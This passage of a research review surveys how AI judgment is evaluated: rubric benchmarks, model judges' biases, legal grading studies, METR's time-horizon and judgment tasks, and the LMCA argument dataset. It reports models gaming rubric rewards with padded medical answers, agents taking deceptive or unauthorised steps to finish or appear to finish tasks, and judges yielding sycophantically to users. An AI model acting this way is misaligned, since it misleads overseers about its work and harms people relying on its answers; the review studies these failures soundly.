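|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
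| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

GPT-5.2 leads and the much older GPT-4o comes last on both sets. The order of the models between them is less stable. If the figure from AI CERTs is right, Gemini drops from a close second to fourth. On the Research set, the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 and beat its successor, GPT-5.1, which scored about 19%. But with only 60 problems, a gap of a few points may depend on which problems the scientists happened to write.

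The drop from 77% to 25% suggests, but doesn't establish, that models are good at problems with set answers and poor at open-ended ones. OpenAI drew roughly this conclusion, saying that models could already help with structured reasoning but that open-ended thinking needed significant work. However, the two sets differ in much more than open-endedness. Different people wrote the problems, and the research problems may be harder. No human experts took either test, so it is unclear how far a good scientist's score would drop.

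The pass mark also affects the size of the gap. A model that earned six points on every research problem would score 0%, while one that earned seven points on a quarter of the problems and two on the rest would score 25%, despite averaging only 3.25 points. The problem writers discarded or changed problems on which OpenAI's own models did well, which lowers the scores and puts those models at a disadvantage against others. Grading is also noisier for the research problems, because a model judge has to apply a rubric instead of comparing two short answers.

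Many research problems aren't very open-ended either. The rubric for one physics problem, about waves in a plasma, gives points for deriving particular equations, so it is closer to a reference answer in several parts than to a test of judgment. According to the paper, its problems are constrained and don't test whether a model can propose new research directions.

Newer models have scored higher than these figures on similar tests. *ScienceArena* (2026) found that the strongest models reach gold-medal scores on olympiad exams in all three sciences. On research problems about materials, GPT-6 Astra earned 53.7% of the available score in *FrontierMat* (2026). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, rose from 36.7% to 55.4% on the same test after specialized training in the field. Training for one kind of problem can therefore bring a model from well behind the leaders to their level.

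### Training models on rubric scores

Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric is a good measure of quality, the answers should also improve on other measures.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with medical questions and small versions of the Qwen3 model. The training reward was the usual weighted sum of criteria. On a medical benchmark scored with similar criteria, the smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, written by doctors and not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Given only the prompt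 "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

The explanation is the same as for Report A. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to produce. Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to see how the reward would change. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Training the model to write shorter answers barely helped. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss.

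*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found a similar reversal. Judges with the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria have gaps, since 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewards including something and only 8.6% concerns errors or things to avoid. The two explanations are compatible, and *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that some aspects of quality can decline during training while the total rubric score rises.

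Training on rubrics is not always harmful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it improved creative and general writing on both kinds of measure, but the results for science were mixed. The smaller model gained 11.1 points on ResearchQA and 3.6 on a multiple-choice science test, but lost 11.2 on the separate measure of whether its answers were appropriate. Two model judges that compared the answers without a rubric disagreed about whether training had helped.

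QUEST's results are also less clear than they look. Reinforcement learning substantially raised its scores on two benchmarks of open-ended reports and slightly lowered them on two tests of difficult questions with reference answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the training may have weakened the model's general reasoning. But they used only 130 questions from one test and 103 from the other, so the small drops could be due to chance. The gain on reports may partly reflect familiarity, since QUEST's four headings come from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two report benchmarks.

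These experiments used fairly small models, and model judges did most of the scoring, so the results can't show how much rubric training has affected the leading commercial systems. They are still a reason to be cautious about rankings on rubric benchmarks, since some developers may train on rubrics much more heavily than others.

### The case for rubrics

Rubrics still have advantages over a single verdict on a whole document. Unlike a win rate, they let anyone with the criteria and the marks see why one report beat another and recalculate the result with different weights, as in the immigration example. Rubric scores can also be very repeatable. GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied by about 0.3 points over three full runs of *LifeSearch*, and the chosen judge reached the same decision all three times on 98.8% of the 402 criteria in a trial. Human readers who ranked whole reports put seven of the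 systems in nearly the same order as the rubrics did, although they judged accuracy, completeness and formatting rather than reasoning specifically.

Some of the faults are also easy to repair. The grouping method from the medical experiment would work on the immigration rubric. If the two criteria for describing the studies and the 5-point criterion for weighing them formed one group worth 11 points, Report A would get none of those points and score 14/25, or 56%, while Report B would still score 84%.

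A better criterion would also not depend on the town study being stronger. It could give 5 points to any report that justifies the weight it places on each study by how the researchers carried it out. Without the penalty or grouping, Report A scores 80%, Report B 84% and Report C 100%. Reports can now earn points for reasoning that the rubric's author didn't foresee, but judging is harder, because the judge must decide whether Report C's point about residents moving away is a good reason or merely sounds like one.

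## Model judges compared with human readers

A model judge needs good judgment to decide whether an unforeseen argument is sound. Researchers usually test that judgment by comparing the model's scores with people's scores for the same answers, but when the scores differ, the people aren't necessarily right.

### Students and models as graders of legal reasoning

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim such as public safety, and whether it was necessary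 in a democratic society. The question of necessity comes closest to open-ended judgment, because the Court has to weigh the interference against its aim.

The model worked in three settings. The basic prompt asked for a structured assessment but did not explain the method. The expert prompt set out the four steps. In the guide setting, the model read the Court's official guide to Article 10, drew up its own list of steps, and applied them.

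Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law graded the answers for 22 cases under an expert's supervision. They recorded whether each step was present and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5 against the Court's own assessment, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated the conciseness of each whole answer from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then applied the same criteria.

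| Setting | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (judges) | Conciseness (students) | Conciseness (judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 4.49 |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.92 |
| Basic prompt | 3.95 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The students and the judges ranked the three settings in the same order. They agreed much less about individual answers, which Raina and colleagues measured in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much graders disagree with how much they would disagree if their scores were randomly shuffled among the answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than shuffling would produce. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two graders order the answers, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point below the students would have a perfect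 rank correlation with them but an alpha below 1.

On comprehensiveness, the model judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. The rank correlation between a judge's scores and the students' average score was 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, however, the judges were no more consistent than the students, with an alpha of 0.08 against 0.11.

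### Shared preferences or noisy human scores

One explanation is that the judges share a preference that has little to do with quality. The best evidence for this is that the students found the necessity step weakest in all three settings, while the judges gave their lowest comprehensiveness scores to the legitimate aim step in two of them. Random noise in the students' scores would probably not produce such a consistent difference.

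A close reading of one case suggests that a model judge could overlook a practical point missing from an answer. A Turkish prison had withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had sent by post. The Court accepted that checking large numbers of printouts would overburden the staff, but GPT-5.4's answers left this out. A grader who checks only that an answer discusses necessity at length would not notice the omission.

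The other explanation is that the students' scores are too noisy to serve as a standard. Most of their ratings were 4 or 5, and the ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to this narrow range. For example, if two graders each give nine answers a 5 and a different answer a 4, they agree exactly on eight of the ten answers, but their alpha is slightly below zero.

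A low alpha means that the students' scores contain little information about which answers are better, even if the students scored carefully. This limits how well any judge can match them. If alpha is treated as a correlation, a fourth student who agreed with the others as well as they agreed among themselves would correlate with their average at only about 0.14, and all three judges did better than that.

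The judges' higher alpha may also come partly from a wider range of scores. With the basic prompt, the judges found the lawfulness step missing in about 18% of cases, compared with 10% for the students. Each missing step scores 0, so judges who agree on what is missing will have a higher alpha even if they disagree about the quality of everything else.

Noise therefore seems to explain most of the weak correlation, and the study doesn't show that a model judge is worse than another law student. The difference over the necessity step is still a reason to distrust the judges on weighing in particular. Their agreement with the students about the three settings is only weak evidence in their favour, because the expert prompt listed the same steps that everyone was grading. All the graders could also consult the Court's own assessment, and nothing similar exists for the immigration question.

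The Court's rulings don't help decide whose scores to trust. The students' comprehensiveness scores barely correlated (0.08) with whether GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly. A model that always predicted a violation would also have been right in 77% of cases.

### Agreement on tasks with and without a target

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do three tasks with a language model: recreate a given picture, write a message to a potential employer, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results with a rubric. To check its grades, three people per task scored 54 of the submissions without knowing which model the participants had used.

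| Task | One human rater with another | GPT-5 with the average of three raters | Expected for a fourth human rater with that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the tasks, the figures in the first two columns are almost equal, at about 0.30, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with one another. But the average of three raters is less noisy than a single rater, so it is easier to match. The last column therefore shows how well another rater of the same kind would match the average, calculated from the first column. By this standard, GPT-5 did at least as well as a person when comparing pictures with a target, but only about half as well on the two tasks without a target. With 54 submissions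 per task, the difference could be due to chance.

The main experiment gives a reason to be careful with human ratings too. Before starting, each participant read a description of a model, sometimes one stronger or weaker than the model they used. People who read about a stronger model began with a higher opinion of their model. This gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work.

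Users' opinions of a model changed according to whether it had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales. The graded quality of the work did not predict the change (−0.01 and 0.11). Morabito and colleagues infer that public leaderboards built on users' preferences partly measure expectations. However, GPT-5 assigned the quality scores, and any errors in them would make a real link between quality and opinion look weaker. The scores did distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so they can't be pure noise. The participants also rated a model they believed they could identify, so the result applies less to readers who compare unlabelled answers.

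### Preferences of model judges and attempts to correct them

Two studies reached different results on whether model judges prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paired 50 answers with longer versions that added detail but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. Both studies included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference probably comes from the methods. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which can hide a preference for length.

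One way to correct for judges' preference for length is to compare answers of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of a popular benchmark that does this. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, and Soumik's judges chose a complete answer over a shortened one 88% to 100% of the time. No prompting method Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge.

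Structure had a larger effect. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10. Human graders can also reward formatting, as they did in GDPval. But two people who read 30 of these pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown preference score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, which should work better because it removes the difference.

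The evidence on confident tone comes from human readers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice that people and models gave to quiz-takers. The people used about 40% more hedging words, and the models used more emphatic ones. The paper suggests that readers may trust an emphatic style more. A direct test on model judges could follow the design Soumik used for formatting, with hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer. The right correction for tone would depend on the task. The Court has to make a firm finding on lawfulness, so vagueness is a fault, but an analyst of the immigration question may have good reason to hedge.

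Model judges can also favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the difference between one position's share of wins and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when the test was repeated, so it would have looked excellent on a check of consistency alone.

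A judge's preference for one position can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a small position preference in Norman and colleagues' test, but on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second text in both orders 794 times and the first text in both orders once. GPT-5.4 had one of the larger position preferences among the 21 judges, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, it was the only one of eight judges without a clear one.

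The usual correction is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on ordinary chatbot answers. On trickier pairs with a clear winner, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%, because many of its correct verdicts became ties. A conflict is still a useful warning that a verdict may be unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 60% to 69% for stable verdicts.

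The most relevant test for analytical judgment is *Tampered ML* (2026), in which models compare an original machine learning study design with a version that contains a planted flaw. Models often chose the original when the two designs were shown in one order but not in the other. In these cases, the more capable models identified the flaw in their stated reasons more than 86% of the time, according to another model judge. A model can therefore find a flaw and still fail to act on it when the order changes. Recording such a case as a tie discards a correct verdict that the model had supported with the right reason.

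Judges may also favour outputs like their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps may reflect real differences in quality rather than bias, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a way to separate bias from quality by measuring how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from another model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies a similar control for quality to models from the same family as the judge. Testers can also hide who wrote each answer and use judges from several developers, as Raina and colleagues did.

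Finally, models tend to agree with the user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user gave it as a reply than when they saw both positions at once. Detailed reasoning persuaded them more, even when its conclusion was wrong. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models judged users' opinions and conduct more leniently when replying to them than in independent evaluations. Both results suggest that a judge should see the competing positions together, without learning which one the user holds. Because this setup reduces the pressure to agree, a model's record as a judge may overstate how well it resists that pressure as a research assistant.

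### Legal exams and the weighing of arguments

Model judges grade some long answers well. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews automatic grading of written legal work and finds that task-specific rubrics are the most effective way to bring model judges closer to human graders. On four American law school finals, GPT-5's scores with the professor's rubric correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93. On German public law exams, its agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.91 (1 is perfect) when it received a sample solution and a grading scheme. In an older study with no sample solution or rubric, open models' grades for German criminal law papers barely correlated with the human grades.

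The strongest judges also do well on pairs of answers where one is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, a set of such pairs, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked the correct answer about 96% of the time. Weaker judges scored much lower, with GPT-4o at 67% and Qwen 3 8B at 65%. On pairs that people had judged by preference, none of the 21 judges matched the human choice more than about 85% of the time. Some of that shortfall must come from people disagreeing with each other.

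A model judge can still make serious errors when it has a rubric. In a Polish study, a model judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The examination committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

A panel of model judges could also make a contested question look more settled than it is. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners interpreted an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. In BenGER, Nagl's benchmark of German case solutions, the model judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. They differed most from the human scores on presentation and on answers that reached their results by a different route from the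 reference solution. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested systematically whether automatic graders of legal answers give credit for defensible alternatives.

Nagl lists weighing, judgment and persuasiveness as an open problem, since criteria fixed in advance may not capture them. The clearest evidence comes from JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys graded legal answers that researchers had written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' verdicts correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they chose between two answers, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4's correlation with the attorneys' orderings was only 0.38 when it compared pairs and 0.20 when it used rubrics. The attorneys evidently recognised quality that the rubrics missed, and GPT-5.4 detected only some of it by comparing pairs. Real answers may be harder to rank, because the researchers made these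 answers better or worse in every respect at once.

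## METR's tests of judgment in AI research

Choosing which experiment to run takes judgment much like that of the attorneys in JudgmentBench, and researchers may wait months to learn whether they chose well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested leading models both on work that requires this kind of judgment and on long programming tasks that a computer can score. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

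### Time horizons on tasks with automatic scoring

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff time people on most of the tasks, run the model six times on every task, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, but on tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

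In November 2026, the time horizons of leading models (the length of tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person) were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. METR had warned in May that its older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of the human times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between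 individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Progress from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

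### Work that passes its tests

METR makes these tasks self-contained and well specified so that a computer can check them, and it warns that they are much cleaner than real work. In 2025 it compared two ways of scoring agents' software work. Automatic scoring runs tests on the code, while in holistic scoring a person judges the whole work, including what the tests don't cover. The agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring.

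The automatic scores evidently left out something that matters to people who use the code, but it was not necessarily judgment. A program can pass every test and still be of little use because nobody can understand how it works or because it ignores the project's conventions. A model could fix both faults without weighing any evidence, much as GPT-5 removed the black squares from its PDFs.

Later tests come closer to measuring judgment. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried before could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's open-ended challenges that spring included working out how to mimic sunlight. Someone working on that problem has to decide whether to match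 sunlight's brightness, its colour or the sharp shadows it casts, and a thorough answer that matches the wrong one is not much help.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the agents that AI companies use internally. When progress is easy to verify, the agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they are significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary will do. METR based this finding on eight open-ended challenges, six benchmarks and information from the companies.

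METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish them, or to appear to finish them. This cheating can inflate automatic scores. METR searches for suspicious runs and has people review them, so even its automatic scores depend partly on human judgment.

### Designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments

The November report added tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The designer of an evaluation has to choose an ability worth measuring, foresee how a model could score well without having that ability, and consider what people would learn from the result. A proposal can have clear instructions, a working scoring program and a sensible budget and still duplicate a test that METR already has. The designer gets no quick feedback, because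 the surest way to judge a design is to build it and run it on several models.

Accounts of the result differ. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are compatible if the bar is lower than readiness for use, since a design can be respectable without being worth the weeks it would take to build. It is therefore safer to say that no design was good enough to use than to say that none was useful, which suggests that the designs had no merit.

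The significance of this failure depends on the number of designs and how often people's designs succeed. If METR adopted one in ten of its own staff's proposals, a model with equally good ideas would have a 59% chance of having none of five proposals accepted, but only about a 0.5% chance of having none of fifty accepted.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task may draw on LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. It calls for a narrower skill than designing an evaluation, because the model only has to recognise how good an argument is, without having to find a question or think of an idea.

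How models are trained may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning needs scores, and work in programming and mathematics can be scored automatically. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rubrics can provide a substitute score, but training on them made the medical answers worse by the doctors' criteria.

Both of METR's results compare models with people rather than with one another, as a leaderboard does. Even if every model is worse than METR's staff at designing evaluations, the models could still rank in the same order as they do on programming tasks. There is little evidence about their order, but it mildly supports a link between performance on graded tasks and judgment. Over roughly a year in which time horizons grew about tenfold, models also went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline. Opus 5.5,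 the only model Faisal names on the design task, also led GDPval-AA in late November.

However, almost any two abilities that improve over time will appear correlated across a year of new models, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies do. Someone choosing a research assistant needs to know whether the order holds among models released at about the same time, and one model's good results can't establish that. METR is careful about this in its own comparisons. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

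### OpenAI's agents on internal research tasks

OpenAI can observe agents in ordinary research because its staff delegate work to them every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

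Success varied more with the kind of task than with its length. In October, agents succeeded 11 percentage points less often on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, a gap of 54 points, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

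This wide gap makes the trend hard to interpret because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the actual increase.

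In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. Mechanical scoring favours tidy tasks, and Naam reasonably expects agents to perform worse on messy ones. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

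The size of these ratios is less convincing. METR's human times come mostly from people who are new to the project, and METR believes these times overestimate how long an expert would take at work. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the code, so the same task would count as longer on METR's scale. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. And Naam only estimated the horizons for METR's tasks, by converting each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index into a task length.

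OpenAI's success rates are mainly evidence about messy work. A researcher has already decided that each task is worth doing, and the agent either completes it or needs help. Writing code for running models is difficult, but the researcher can usually find out whether it works. If researchers don't trust agents to choose a research direction, they won't delegate that choice, so it won't appear in the success rate. OpenAI's earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), described its system in September as a research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

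The interviews in the November post address judgment more directly. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The researchers build the models and have a stake in both the agents' success and their own usefulness, but their opinions suggest that agents are starting to contribute ideas, which the success rates could not have shown.

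Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which falls between completing set tasks and choosing a research direction. A broad prompt leaves more decisions to the model than a detailed one, but a supervisor can correct bad decisions. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

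### How far the two judgment tasks can be trusted

METR concedes that it has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and "especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But he said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

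The small number of tasks also makes the pace of improvement hard to judge. A change from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within about a year is fast by most standards, but it doesn't establish a rate, because nobody knows whether the step from a borderline design to one METR would use is larger or smaller than the last one. Researchers disagree about whether the gap will persist.

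METR's staff both set the design task and graded the results. They were the right people to grade them, because the question was whether METR could use the designs. Their verdicts are weaker evidence about research judgment in general, because another organisation might want evaluations that METR would turn down. If the graders knew that a model had written a design, they may also have read it less generously. Using outside graders and mixing in designs by people, without labelling who wrote each one, would help with both problems.

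A more serious objection is that the staff know far more about METR than the models do. They know which evaluations the organisation already runs, which ones failed and why, and what it plans to study next. A model without this knowledge could reason well and still propose something METR has already tried and dropped. But models also did worse than people on the philosophical task, where the objection is weaker because an argument contains most of what a reader needs to assess it.

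When METR measures time horizons, it generally gives people the same instructions as the models and compares the results to the work of a new hire. It could do the same for the design task by giving several new hires the models' brief. Staff would then score the new hires' designs mixed in with the models'. If METR rejected the new hires' designs just as often, the models' failure would mostly reflect how little they knew about METR.

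## Rating critiques of philosophical arguments

A philosophical argument is a good test of judgment because a reader can assess it without inside knowledge of an organisation such as METR, even when nobody can establish whether its conclusion is true. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) applies this idea using positions on disputed questions, critiques of those positions, and experts' ratings of the critiques. A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

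*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is designed for what it calls conceptual questions. These have no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Researchers broadly agree on how to find out whether a chemical causes cancer, so that question isn't conceptual. The immigration question is a mixture, since deciding what should count as "support" for social spending is largely conceptual, while measuring whether support fell is empirical.

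### Arguments and conclusions

The method assumes that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than philosophical conclusions, especially when the reader can see what has already been argued. It also assumes that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

The paper's example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob has two objections. His first is that consequences are not all that matters. Many people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. His second objection is that utilitarianism is hard to apply to infinite amounts of well-being, because adding to an infinite total doesn't make it larger.

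Both objections are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The point about infinity is nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases, and a simple version of the trolley objection is weak if she has already discussed similar cases. The trolley objection is more central to utilitarianism, but it always relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous. A committed utilitarian could agree with all of this. The example therefore supports the first thesis, including the part about context.

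It gives less support to the second thesis. Someone who rates both of Bob's objections highly still has to weigh them against the arguments for utilitarianism and work out whether rival theories face equally serious problems. Cooper and colleagues point out that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments, but the fact that this practice is common doesn't show that it works. They also observe that few major philosophical debates have been settled, even though both sides often accept the same arguments as important. That is good evidence for the first thesis but counts somewhat against the second. A weaker version of the second is hard to deny, since someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one will reach a sound conclusion only by luck. A poor score on LMCA is therefore more informative about a model's judgment than a good one.

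### The seven ratings

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose X and Y are independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the position is that Z, which follows from either, has a 75% chance. Refuting X would cut the chance of Z to 50%, a third less than before, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores, 1/6, is roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes.

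Cooper and colleagues score models on these scales using only the product of the strength and centrality ratings, because raters often found that they could describe the same critique as a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one.

Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Clarity is how well a reader can work out the exact meaning after some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof scores highly. Dead weight is the share of the text that adds nothing to the critique, such as an unspecific complaint that the position ignores the complexities of an issue. The single issue rating measures whether the critique keeps to one point. For the overall rating, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation in an otherwise rambling, mistaken text might get 0.5.

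Unlike the rubrics for research reports, these scales don't list the points a good answer should make, so an LMCA rater could give full credit to an objection nobody foresaw, such as Report C's point about residents moving away.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" by deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which is supposedly impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. Both premises look factual, and it follows from them that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

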